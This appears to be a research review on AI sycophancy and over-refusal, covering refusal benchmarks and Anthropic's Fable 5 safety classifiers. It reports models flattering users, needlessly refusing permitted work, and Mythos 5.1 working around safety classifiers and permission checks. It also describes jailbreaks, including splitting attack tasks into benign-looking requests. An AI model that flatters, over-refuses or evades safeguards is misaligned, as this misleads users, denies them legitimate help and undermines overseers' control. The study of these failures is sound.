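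Hong and colleagues also compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions. The 8-billion-parameter Llama kept its position after the first objection in 94% of debates as a base model but only 45% after tuning. For models with 14 billion parameters or more, tuning made almost no difference or helped. The comparison can't separate the effects of fine-tuning from those of preference training, but it suggests that results from small models may overstate how much tuning harms large ones.

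### How sycophantic are current models?

Different tests give very different agreement rates for the same model. In Yang's opinion test, the released OLMo 3 sided with the user 93.5% of the time. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai, 2026) reports a rate of 12%. In Yang's test, users described themselves and asked the model to choose between two positions, whereas in Shah's they stated an opinion and added a question such as "Don't you agree?" Neither figure measures factual error, because many of the opinions were matters of taste or politics.

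Across the 13 small open models that Shah and colleagues tested, agreement ranged from 12% to 100%, and model size had no clear effect. Instructions given at the time of use also changed how often models agreed. Llama 3.1 8B agreed with 36% of opinions as a plain assistant, but with only 5% on average when told to play one of 275 characters. With the same change in instructions, Gemma 3 1B rose from 37% to 59%. Nine of the 13 models agreed more when playing more agreeable characters. Shah and colleagues sorted the answers by matching keywords, which may misclassify replies that acknowledge an opinion before rejecting it.

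The diagnosis experiment described earlier is more relevant to the assistants most people use. In it, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna gave in to a near miss in roughly 11 to 16% of conversations. The companies' strongest models may behave differently, and assistants may agree less with a patient who mentions a belief once instead of insisting on it.

### What happens inside a model that agrees

Researchers can now trace part of how a user's opinion displaces a correct answer. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, studied three open assistants with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They selected questions that a model answered correctly on its own but got wrong after the user said, for example, "I believe the answer is (B)".

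Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, small components that copy information from one part of the text to another. Chen and colleagues ran a model on a question with and without the user's opinion. In the run that included the opinion, they then replaced some of the internal activity with the matching activity from the other run. If this restored the correct answer, the replaced activity had been carrying the user's influence.

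In Llama 3.1 8B, the influence appeared around layer 12, while the model settled on an answer only from layer 17 onwards. A few early attention heads transmitted most of this influence. Replacing the output of the four most important heads cut sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5% on the selected questions. Largely the same heads were involved when the user described the wrong answer without naming it, so they weren't just copying a letter or word.

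When the user only asked "Are you sure?", just four of the ten most influential early heads were the same as before. Several of the others strongly encoded the correct answer, and Chen and colleagues conclude that these heads suppress it. A model thus seems to move towards the user's answer when the user states an opinion, and away from its own when the user only objects.

The push is closer to what the hypothesis of learned avoidance predicts, because the model still represents the correct answer when it abandons that answer. But the finding doesn't show that the model avoids the answer because judges once marked it down. Fine-tuning on examples in which an assistant apologises and changes its answer could have produced the same heads.

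Chen and colleagues compared the assistant version of Llama 3.1 with its base model to see what later training had changed. Seven of the ten most important early heads were the same in both. The assistant's strongest early heads had more than twice the effect they had in the base model, while the heads that retrieve answers had hardly changed. Later training therefore amplified an existing response to opinions, as the reweighting formula predicts, though either fine-tuning or preference training could have caused this. The comparison covered only stated opinions, so it is unknown whether the heads that respond to "Are you sure?" had the same role in the base model.

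## How do models learn to refuse harmless requests that look dangerous?

A model can learn to refuse harmless requests even if no judge has marked down a harmless answer. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and the models also learn to refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Raters have sometimes made models more cautious by rewarding evasive replies or by giving reward models too few examples of bad refusals.

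### Raters who rewarded evasion

An early Anthropic assistant often refused to answer controversial questions. After one objectionable message, it could go on giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) attributes this to crowd-workers who had rewarded evasive replies to harmful messages. Their instructions asked them only to choose the more harmless reply, which favored refusals such as "I can't answer that".

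The way Anthropic collected the ratings also mattered. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), workers tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful of two replies at each turn. The model learned from these choices what to avoid, but beyond the first turn it never learned how to respond well to a harmful request, for example by explaining the problem and trying to change the user's mind.

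When Bai and colleagues later compared finished models, they told workers to prefer a thoughtful reply to an evasive one if the two were equally harmless. Under this instruction, an assistant trained on the old ratings scored worse on harmlessness as training continued, probably because it was becoming more evasive. The raters' apparent preference for evasive replies therefore seems to have depended on their instructions, although Anthropic had also changed its supplier of workers.

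These raters judged replies to harmful messages, which a model should decline in some form, so they rewarded a poor way of declining. This caution explains over-refusal only if the model also applies it to harmless requests.

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment at OpenAI in which researchers wrote a policy for which requests a model should refuse. Experienced annotators scored four replies to each prompt from 1 to 7. The first model trained on these scores refused every harmless request in the test set.

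The annotators hadn't asked for models to refuse harmless requests. Only a third of their data on harmless requests included a low-scoring refusal, so examples of good refusals outnumbered examples of bad ones by three to one. The resulting reward model scored a needless refusal almost as highly as a helpful answer. Safety comparisons were enough to produce a model that refused everything, even though they made up only 1% of the reward model's training data.

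The researchers then added a refusal, marked as a bad reply, to the data for every harmless request, and trained again. They compared the result with a model trained only to be helpful and with one trained on rule-based rewards. In the rule-based method, a language model answers narrow yes-or-no questions about each reply, such as whether it refuses, and a formula turns the answers into a reward. Human evaluators found these rates:

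| Training | Harmless requests refused | Replies with disallowed content |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 1.9% | 6.4% |
| With human safety ratings, corrected | 15.3% | 0.0% |
| With rule-based rewards | 3.0% | 2.7% |

Mu and colleagues warn that annotators with vague instructions rely on their own biases, which can make a model too cautious. In one experiment, some annotators preferred replies about self-harm that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which wouldn't have helped people in other countries. But the annotators behind the 15.3% had detailed guidelines, so vague instructions don't explain that figure well.

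### How a refusal spreads

Developers often teach refusal by fine-tuning a model on harmful requests paired with refusals. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, argue that the model then ties refusal to everything in those requests, including the harmless parts. One of their examples is a request for help with a fake testimonial video, in which actors would pose as customers. The deception makes the request harmful, but the request also includes "can you help me" and the ordinary task of creating a video. A model that ties refusal to those parts may later refuse someone who wants help with an honest video.

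Xue and colleagues call these harmless cues refusal triggers. To test the idea, they had GPT-4o remove the harm from each training request and keep the rest. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet legally and securely. They also wrote three rephrasings of each trigger, each less similar to the original than the last. They then took a version of Llama 3 that rarely refused anything, fine-tuned it, and measured how often it refused these harmless requests.

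| Harmless request | Before training | Trained on refusals alone | Trained on refusals and ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Close paraphrase | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| One detail dropped | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Loose rewrite | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

The model trained only on refusals refused nearly everything, so its results are weak evidence of what triggers a refusal. The last column is better evidence. Refusals carried only a fifth of the weight in that model's training, and it refused less often as the wording moved away from the harmful original.

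The researchers next changed the harmless examples used in training. With about 22,000 ordinary instructions and answers, the model refused 57% of a set of general requests. With only 248 examples that taught it to answer the triggers themselves, it refused 21%, still well above the 5% it refused before any safety training. Protection against harmful requests also weakened a little. On one test, the share of harmful requests that got past the model rose from 1.4% to 8.0%, compared with 86% before safety training.

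With the ordinary examples, the model also refused 96% of grade-school maths problems, which have little in common with requests for help with a crime. Resemblance therefore doesn't explain all the refusals, and the model seems to have learned a general habit of refusing. With the 248 targeted examples, it refused only 1% of the maths problems. Xue and colleagues counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which can miscount individual replies but is unlikely to produce a gap this large.

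Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, found that refusals spread similarly with a milder training mixture of 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals. Two of their three models learned to reject over 90% of harmful prompts, but refusals of harmless prompts that looked dangerous rose above 20%. The two rates rose together during training. In the smallest model, even the probability of refusing a harmless question about hurricanes temporarily rose to about 10%.

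Their explanation starts from what one training step does. Suppose the model trains on a harmful prompt $x$ paired with a refusal. The probability that it refuses another prompt $x'$ then changes roughly in proportion to how similarly the model treats the two prompts:

$$\Delta P(\text{refuse} \mid x') \;\propto\; K(x', x)$$

Here $K$ compares gradients, the directions in which training on each prompt would change the model's parameters. If the gradients point the same way, what the model learns from $x$ also applies to $x'$. Lu and colleagues measured $K$ on small sets of prompts and found that it was high between harmful prompts and their harmless lookalikes, and that fine-tuning hardly changed it. When they first trained models to represent the two kinds of prompt differently, the same safety training caused fewer needless refusals. This result is better evidence that the similarity causes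 needless refusals than the similarity alone.

In *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers to tell malicious prompts from ordinary ones by a model's internal activity. When tested on harmless prompts that models tend to refuse, the classifiers labelled them malicious. But the training data included no harmless prompts on dangerous topics, so the classifiers may have learned to recognise the topic instead of the harm.

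In the bad-reputation account, a judge first marks down a correct answer because it looks bad. In these fine-tuning experiments, however, nobody marked down an answer to a harmless request for looking suspicious, and every refusal in the training data was a correct response to a harmful request. The model became too cautious because it learned the wrong boundary between requests to answer and requests to refuse, and it would have done so even if every judge had perfect information.

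### How researchers count needless refusals

XSTest, the early test of harmless questions, also contains 200 harmful counterparts. Röttger and colleagues made them by changing the harmless questions as little as possible, for example turning "kill a Python process" into "kill a person". The counterparts help identify models that answer everything, and developers could use the same kind of pairs to score models in training. A 2023 model from the French company Mistral fully refused under 1% of the harmless questions but only 23.5% of the harmful ones. With a short safety instruction added, it refused 9.6% of the harmless questions and 87.5% of the harmful ones. Adding the instruction required no further training, so a developer can also make a model over-refuse by telling it to be careful.

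Röttger and colleagues attribute the failures to "lexical overfitting", meaning models react to a word such as "kill" and ignore what the sentence means. They suspect such words appeared mostly in harmful requests during safety training, but they couldn't check this because the training data was private. Their explanation is an early version of the refusal-trigger account, limited to single words and phrases.

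XSTest became too easy for later models, so *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) used language models to build a set of 80,000 prompts. A model with few restrictions wrote harmful prompts and rewrote each into five that should be safe but look dangerous. Three other models voted on whether each result was harmless. The researchers then selected about 1,000 of the passing prompts that at least three leading models had refused, and added 600 harmful prompts as a check.

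In a comparison with expert labels, the three voting models passed 16% of harmful prompts as safe. Cui and colleagues calculate that if a tenth of the prompts were harmful before the vote, 1.8% would be harmful after it. In a set of 80,000, that is about 1,450 prompts, more than the whole hard set contains. Models refuse harmful prompts more often than harmless ones, so selecting prompts that several models refused will tend to pick out the mislabelled ones. Some refusals in the hard set may therefore be correct.

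Neither test checks answers against a developer's rules. XSTest relies on its creators' view of what is clearly safe, and OR-Bench relies on the vote. Röttger and colleagues accept that a developer might reasonably want its model to refuse to plan a massacre for a television show, because attackers often disguise requests as fiction. If the developer's rules forbid such answers, the refusal isn't over-refusal. Mu and colleagues' experiment avoids this problem because they labelled the prompts using a written policy.

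Researchers also have to decide which replies count as refusals. In Röttger's study, a program that searched for standard phrases counted a helpful reply about a dead hamster as a refusal because it began with "I'm sorry to hear". *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that phrase matching agreed with the human consensus on 90.0% of replies to XSTest, and a trained classifier on 96.3%. The annotators disagreed with each other about replies that helped only in part. Automated graders can be much less accurate on other material. Annotators for *The Alignment Veto* (2025) checked 500 replies that a grader had labelled as refusals and found a substantive answer in 27.2% of them.

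### How often do models over-refuse?

The largest recent comparison is *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, May 2026), an audit of 21 models whose weights anyone can download. The models refused between 0.04% and 40.7% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts, with a median of about 3%. The table shows part of the range.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered unsafely |
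|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.04% | 13.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.7% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Airavata 7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Qwen 2.5 7B did well on both measures, so a model of this size can reject harmful requests without refusing many harmless ones. A developer can also quickly change how often its models refuse harmless requests. The newer Llama model refused only a third as many harmless prompts as the older one and was almost as safe.

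Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation (−0.03) between over-refusal and harmful compliance, and conclude that the two are largely independent. But that result depends on one model, the Indian model Airavata, which refused by far the most harmless prompts and still answered many harmful ones. Across the other 20 models, the correlation is about −0.4, so models that refused more harmless prompts tended to answer fewer harmful ones, though this figure is uncertain with so few models. In 2024, Cui and colleagues had found a much closer link, with a rank correlation of 0.89 between rejecting harmful prompts and rejecting harmless ones, but they used the hard prompts and included commercial models.

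The audit's refusal counts are fairly reliable, because two automated graders ranked the models almost identically. But a model's refusal rate depends heavily on the test. Airavata refused 40.7% of harmless prompts on OR-Bench and only 1.6% on XSTest. The audit also left out the commercial assistants most people use, and its models are at least a generation behind the strongest ones of late 2026. Its median therefore doesn't show how often today's leading assistants over-refuse.

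Longer conversations may produce more refusals than single questions. Yuan and colleagues wrote 30 scenarios, such as a sociology student debating controversial issues, each with 20 questions that were harmless in that setting. DeepSeek-R1 fully answered about 96% of harmless single questions but only a little over 60% of these. Much of the increase in refusals could come from the test's design, because the model saw the scenario only at the first turn. After that, it saw only the current question and at most four of its own earlier replies. Many of the questions would be harmful without the scenario, so some of the later refusals may have been reasonable.

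### Defenders whose questions look like attacks

Security work is the hardest case. A question about killing a Python process only sounds dangerous, but an answer to the network defender's question about persistence mechanisms could help an attacker. Misunderstood words therefore can't explain all the refusals that Campbell and colleagues counted among student defenders.

Their analysis suggests that models react to a request's topic. Predicting refusals from a numerical summary of each prompt's meaning scored 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Predicting them from only the presence of attack words and statements of authorisation scored 0.57. Refused prompts also tended to be close in meaning to other refused prompts. Refusal triggers would produce this pattern if they can be topics as well as words, but so would a judge who distrusted the whole topic.

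Stating authorisation seems to make refusal more likely, but the evidence is limited. Models refused 50.0% of prompts that contained both an attack word and a statement of authorisation, compared with 28.7% of those with an attack word alone. The study's overall rates imply that only about ten of the 2,390 prompts contained both.

Campbell and colleagues also had a model rewrite refused prompts to remove the statement of authorisation, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. But if they retried only the refused prompts, the rate could not have risen, and they report no control in which they sent the same prompts again unchanged.

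If the effect is real, it could reflect a reasonable inference. The study's rates imply that about 6% of these defenders' prompts mentioned authorisation. If attackers claim authorisation more often than that, the claim is evidence of an attack. A defender who truthfully makes it then looks more like an attacker, just as the mechanic who replaces an engine that needs replacing looks more like a dishonest one. The effect could also come from crude generalisation, if the claim became a refusal trigger as other phrases do.

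Campbell's program may also have overcounted refusals, because it flagged any reply with a phrase such as "potentially malicious" or "could be used for", and such phrases are normal in security advice. This may partly explain why the highest refusal rate, 43.8%, was for system hardening, the routine work of making a computer's settings more secure.

In a check of 200 replies, the program flagged 100 as refusals and people identified 70, with agreement on 160 replies. So 35 of the 100 flagged replies weren't refusals, and the program missed five refusals. If the same error rates held for the whole collection, false alarms and misses would roughly cancel out, leaving the overall refusal rate near 12%. Comparisons between kinds of prompt are less reliable, because replies about attacks are more likely to contain the phrases the program flags.

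### Penalties or crude generalisation?

Reward models can also generalise crudely. In the early Anthropic work, a reward model trained only on comparisons of harmlessness scored the less helpful of two answers higher more than half the time. Training against it would penalise good answers to harmless requests, as the theory requires. The raters had compared replies to provocative messages and hadn't marked down any harmless help, but the reward model extended their judgements to requests the raters had never seen.

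The judge's ability also affects over-refusal. Mu and colleagues repeated their rule-based training with graders of different sizes. The smallest answered 44% of the yes-or-no questions correctly and the largest 94%. Models trained with larger graders over-refused less, while safety stayed about the same. This fits the prediction that better-informed judges reduce over-refusal, though the small graders made mistakes because they lacked ability, and nothing suggests that they were suspicious.

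Mu's experiment also gives a rough upper limit on how much raters' penalties contributed to over-refusal in one case. Correcting for the missing examples reduced over-refusal from 100% to about 15%, compared with about 2% for the model trained only to be helpful. The raters' own judgments therefore account for at most about 13 percentage points, and sparse data could explain some of those. This 2024 experiment covers one company's policy, so the split may differ elsewhere.

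Crude generalisation is the better-supported cause of over-refusal. Fine-tuning alone can produce high rates of over-refusal, while none of these studies shows a rater marking down a correct, harmless answer because it looked dangerous. Judges seem to matter more for how much of this caution remains, because training can remove needless refusals only if the judge scores them lower than helpful answers. How much each cause contributes in commercial assistants is unknown, partly because a separate safety classifier may produce some of the refusals users see.

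## Do deployed safety classifiers withhold legitimate help, and is their caution justified?

Deployed safety classifiers do withhold legitimate help, sometimes by design. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers diverted almost every biology question to a weaker model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company knew this would frustrate legitimate users but accepted it because misuse could be catastrophic. The choice was reasonable as a temporary measure, but Anthropic's announcements don't include enough figures to show whether the remaining caution does more good than harm.

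### How the filters work

Fable 5 is the same model as Claude Mythos 5, but it has extra classifiers and is open to everyone, while Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to vetted partners. The classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (collecting a model's answers to train a competing model), according to Anthropic's launch announcement. When a classifier fires, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told. Software developers who connect to Fable 5 directly get no substitute answer unless they set one up, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.

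Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. It no longer trusted that approach, partly because the new model could do real scientific work. In one test, Mythos-class models outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. This skill is useful for gene therapy but could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Developing a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months, so Anthropic launched the model with a broad one.

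Anthropic also tests its models without these classifiers, which helps to show whether the model or the classifiers withheld help. Without them, Fable 5 refused 0.01% of harmless requests on sensitive topics, and 0.59% with the standing instructions used in the consumer app, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1. Anthropic wrote the test prompts itself, and they may include little advanced biology or security work, where the model could be more cautious. Even so, the classifiers clearly caused the blocking of biology at launch.

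### What users met

On the day Fable 5 was released, Rob Patro, who maintains a widely used program for analysing gene activity, asked it to plan a rewrite of the program in another programming language (*Fable is not a useful model*, Patro, 2026). A classifier immediately flagged the request and offered to send it to Opus 4.8. Patro had already converted other software with Opus models, so the task was hardly beyond publicly available models. The program's subject may have set off the biology classifier, although the request was about code.

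Security workers had similar trouble. Rob T. Lee, head of research at the SANS Institute, told CSO that the system rerouted his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that some users' sessions stopped mid-task.

Such complaints can't show how common the problem was. Anthropic reported that classifiers fired in fewer than 5% of sessions, but an average over all users can hide a much higher rate among those who work in a filtered field. If 3% of sessions concerned biology and a classifier interrupted every one of them, the average could still be below 5%. Independent measurement was also difficult. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, Anthropic's coding tool recorded a switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log entry, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model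 had answered.

In July, Anthropic described how it wanted the security classifiers to treat four kinds of request.

| Kind of request | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware, evading antivirus software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
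| Benign | Debugging, incident response, analysing malware | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

The network defender's question about a persistence mechanism fits two of these categories. Anthropic lists persistence as high-risk dual use, but malware analysis as benign. It says that whether high-risk work is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing it and with what authorisation, which is the hidden state a classifier usually can't observe.

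### What Anthropic loosened

In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's "constitution", the rules for which content to allow or block. It described harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts, produced new training examples from the rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Users could now get Fable 5's help with lab results, symptoms and ordinary biology lessons.

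Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 therefore wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The company also kept a "safety margin" of very likely harmless requests that the classifier still blocks.

Fallbacks can become less frequent for several reasons. The classifier may have become better at distinguishing harmless requests from dangerous ones. The developer may have decided to allow a kind of request that it used to block. Or the developer may have made the classifier less sensitive, so that it triggers on fewer harmless requests but lets more dangerous ones through. Anthropic attributes the August change to better discrimination and a smaller margin, and didn't announce that it was allowing any dual-use research. But it gave no rate of missed requests before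 or after the change, and said only that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content.

The September release of Fable 5.1 brought a similar reduction for cybersecurity work. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 'sets a new standard'* reports 60% fewer false positives, while Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could see roughly 60% fewer interventions per session. These measures differ because an intervention can be a correct block.

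Part of the reduction probably came from widening what is allowed. Fable 5.1 lets all users search source code for security flaws. It still blocks the same search in compiled programs, a practice Anthropic considers more typical of attackers.

There is also evidence that the newer classifiers are better at telling harmful requests from legitimate ones. Anthropic took real security-related sessions with older models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5's did, though more than those of Opus 5, which is less capable at hacking. Anthropic had never intended to block such work, so a wider definition of what is allowed can't easily explain the improvement. The new classifiers also caught nearly every harmful example in a separate test, but scores were too close to perfect for the test to detect a small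 loss of sensitivity. Anthropic hasn't said how much of the 60% came from each change.

### When blocking a harmless request is the right decision

Blocking can be right even when a request is almost certainly harmless. Let $p$ be the probability that a request is harmful, $c$ the cost of blocking a harmless one and $m$ the cost of missing a harmful one. Blocking costs $(1-p)c$ on average and allowing costs $pm$, so blocking is better when

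$$p > \frac{c}{c+m}.$$

A high share of false positives doesn't prove that a filter is too cautious. If missing a harmful request does 1,000 times as much harm as blocking a harmless one, the filter should block any request with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. It could then block 999 harmless requests for every harmful one and still be making the right decision.

Suppose that one request in 100,000 is harmful, and that a classifier blocks 99% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. For every 100,000 requests, it blocks about 1,000 harmless ones to stop a single harmful one. If missing a harmful request is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the filter prevents about as much harm as it causes. Retraining that removes 85% of the false blocks, or about 850 per 100,000 requests, is then a clear gain unless the classifier begins to miss most harmful requests. But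 if a miss is 100,000 times as bad as a false block, a rise in the miss rate from 1% to about 1.9% would cancel the whole gain, which is why the missing figures for August matter.

The comparison should count only the harm that a block causes or prevents. A blocked user who gets an answer from Opus 4.8 loses less than one who gets no answer. If that answer is 80% as useful as Fable 5's, a false block does a fifth as much harm, and the threshold for blocking falls from 0.1% to 0.02%. Passing requests to a weaker model can therefore justify a more cautious filter. But if the weaker model would help an attacker just as much, blocking prevents no harm and only inconveniences legitimate users.

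In June, researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every other model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Blocking this behaviour therefore prevents little harm directly.

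Anthropic gives another reason for blocking such requests. Many jailbreaks (prompts that get around safeguards) unlock only slightly more than the classifier normally allows. If the classifier starts blocking well before requests become dangerous, a minor jailbreak reaches only low-risk material. This is a sound argument for some safety margin, but it doesn't show how wide the margin should be.

A wide margin also can't stop every attack. Testers at Trajectory Labs divided attack tasks into requests that each looked defensive or educational, and Fable 5.1 answered them without being given the overall goal. In four sessions the testers obtained a working exploit, each time with a weaker model supplying critical steps. To stop this approach, a classifier would have to block many of the questions that defenders and students ask.

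Published tests of the security filter give some idea of its miss rate. In June, Anthropic reported that a new classifier blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. An automated attacker built by the security company Gray Swan later tried to get useful information from Fable 5.1 on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions. It succeeded on two dual-use questions and no harmful ones. With no successes in 100 attempts, the true rate could still be up to about 3%. These tests also can't measure how many dangerous requests from real users get through, because a developer doesn't know which ones its classifiers missed.

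When Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a broad biology filter, the realistic alternative was to delay the model for everyone. People asking biology questions in the app still had Opus 4.8, previously the best model generally available to them, and everyone else gained a better one. That makes the initial over-blocking easier to defend, but only for as long as a more precise filter wasn't possible. Blocking an ordinary question about symptoms became an error once the classifier could recognise it without missing more dangerous requests.

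The continuing block on virology is harder to judge. Many legitimate virology requests closely resemble dangerous ones, so preventing a rare catastrophe may require blocking some of them. Anthropic didn't publish its estimate of how likely such requests are to be harmful or how heavily it weighs failing to block a harmful one, so outsiders can't apply the rule to its decision.

### Does the model learn from the filter?

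A classifier's verdicts change the assistant only if developers train the assistant on them. The 85% reduction in August came from retraining the classifier, while users kept using Fable 5. The diverted biology questions are therefore not an example of learned avoidance, even though the classifier flags harmless requests because of how they look.

At launch, Anthropic said it would keep traffic from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days and wouldn't use it to train new Claude models. It could still use the traffic to find and reduce the filter's false positives. The promise not to train on this traffic doesn't cover the filter's classifications of other data, such as prompts written for training. Anthropic also trains its models to decline dangerous requests, which could produce learned refusals separately from the filter.

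A filter can still influence what a model does during a task. Anthropic's internal monitoring found cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks to finish what a user had asked for. These and similar cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored outputs.

Users can't easily identify the cause of a poor answer when safeguards are hidden. At launch, Anthropic's hidden safeguards weakened some of Fable 5's answers about developing advanced AI. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After protests, the company apologised and replaced the hidden safeguards with a visible switch to an Opus model.

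For Fable 5.2, released in November, Anthropic instead limited some AI research skills during training, according to a spokesperson quoted in *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026). This changes the model itself, but it weakens a skill and does not necessarily teach the model to avoid answers it could give. When users accused Claude of sabotaging their work, the spokesperson denied it and attributed some reports to "overcaution", in which Claude becomes too attached to rules it has made for itself during long tasks.

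### Was Anthropic afraid of looking careless?

Anthropic's response to the Amazon report is the best evidence that outside judgement made the company more cautious. On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government restricted foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of the report. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. By the time the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, Anthropic had trained the new classifier to block the technique. It acknowledged that the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

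Anthropic's position here resembles that of the expert in a bad-reputation model. It considered the exposed behaviour routine defensive work, but to a government that could stop it from selling its product, the behaviour looked dangerous. Anthropic then withheld more legitimate help. However, the government may have been reacting to more than appearances, since a successful bypass is evidence about the strength of a developer's safeguards. Anthropic also doesn't describe protecting its reputation as a motive. Nor can the order explain the broad filters at launch, which predated it. Anthropic justified those filters by the risk of misuse and its wish to release the model quickly.

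Customers pushed Anthropic to be less cautious. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its interventions. Axios describes the September changes as addressing a major criticism from developers. In the model by Lukyanov and colleagues, safe advice leaves an expert's reputation unchanged, but here people could see when Fable 5 withheld an answer, and they complained. A developer in this position can lose business by being too cautious as well as by seeming careless, so it has a reason to improve its filters that the mechanic who did needless tune-ups lacked.

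## Are flattery and over-refusal one failure or two?

Flattery and over-refusal look more like two failures than one. Users tend to reward flattery and punish refusals, while judges who look for harm can favour refusals. They could still be a single failure if a model learns to produce whatever its current judge approves of, flattering one judge and refusing for another. Versions of OpenAI's o3 model behave somewhat like this in coding tasks, but the experiments that showed this didn't measure flattery or needless refusals.

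### What users think of refusals

On the website Chatbot Arena, people type a prompt, read two models' answers, and vote for the better one or declare a tie. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed 49,938 of these votes. A classifier sorted refusals into ethical ones, which cite harm, law or propriety, and technical ones, which cite a limitation such as having no live data.

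Ordinary answers won 36% of their comparisons, technical refusals 16% and ethical refusals 8%. Ethical refusals won only 4% of the time against ordinary answers.

Voters were slightly more forgiving of ethical refusals when the prompt was harmful. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 30% of the prompts that models refused on ethical grounds. Refusals won 11% of the comparisons on flagged prompts and 7% on the rest. The unflagged prompts included jokes and questions about cheating in video games, so many of those refusals were probably needless, though Pasch didn't check them against the developers' rules.

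These voters wrote the prompts themselves, so they knew why they were asking. A network defender who votes on an answer about malware has no reason to suspect that it will help an attacker. The patient with the wrong diagnosis can't tell whether a correction is right. Users therefore know the hidden state in a dual-use request but often know little about the one behind a correction. Their votes are unlikely to cause over-refusal, but they are a poor guide to safety because an attacker would also vote for a helpful answer.

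### What language models think of refusals

In a follow-up study, *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judge the same pairs of answers. The table's last two columns give the estimated drop in an answer's chance of winning when it is a refusal, controlling for length and whether the other answer was also a refusal.

| Judge | Ethical refusals won | Lost | Tied | Penalty for an ethical refusal | Penalty for a technical refusal |
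|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 8% | 51% | 41% | 32 points | 20 points |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 50% | 19% | 12 points | 20 points |
| Llama 3 70B | 27% | 58% | 15% | 23 points | 29 points |

The rise from 8% to about 30% overstates how lenient the models were, because they declared fewer ties than users did. GPT-4o marked ethical refusals as the loser about as often as users did. Excluding ties, ethical refusals won 14% of comparisons judged by users, 38% of those judged by GPT-4o and 32% of those judged by Llama. The difference was much smaller for technical refusals, so the models seem to be lenient mainly toward ethical refusals.

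Pasch suggests that developers trained the two models to favor caution, so the models reward it in other models' responses. If so, using them as judges could pass the caution on to new models. Another possible explanation, based on the reputation models, is that the user knows why they asked but GPT-4o doesn't. Pasch's data can't separate these explanations, because the users and the models differ in both training and knowledge.

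Neither model preferred refusals. Both were choosing the better answer overall, though, and a grader told to look for harm could favour refusals much more. Anthropic's early crowd-workers rewarded evasion under such instructions, so a judge's instructions may matter more than whether the judge is human.

### How opposing judges can produce both faults

If these were the only influences, a model trained on users' votes should refuse less and flatter more, as ChatGPT did after OpenAI added a reward based on users' ratings. A model trained on safety graders' scores should refuse more. It might also flatter less, but only where graders treat agreement as harmful. They might penalize agreement with a user's dangerous plan, for example, but have no obvious reason to penalize praise for a bad poem.

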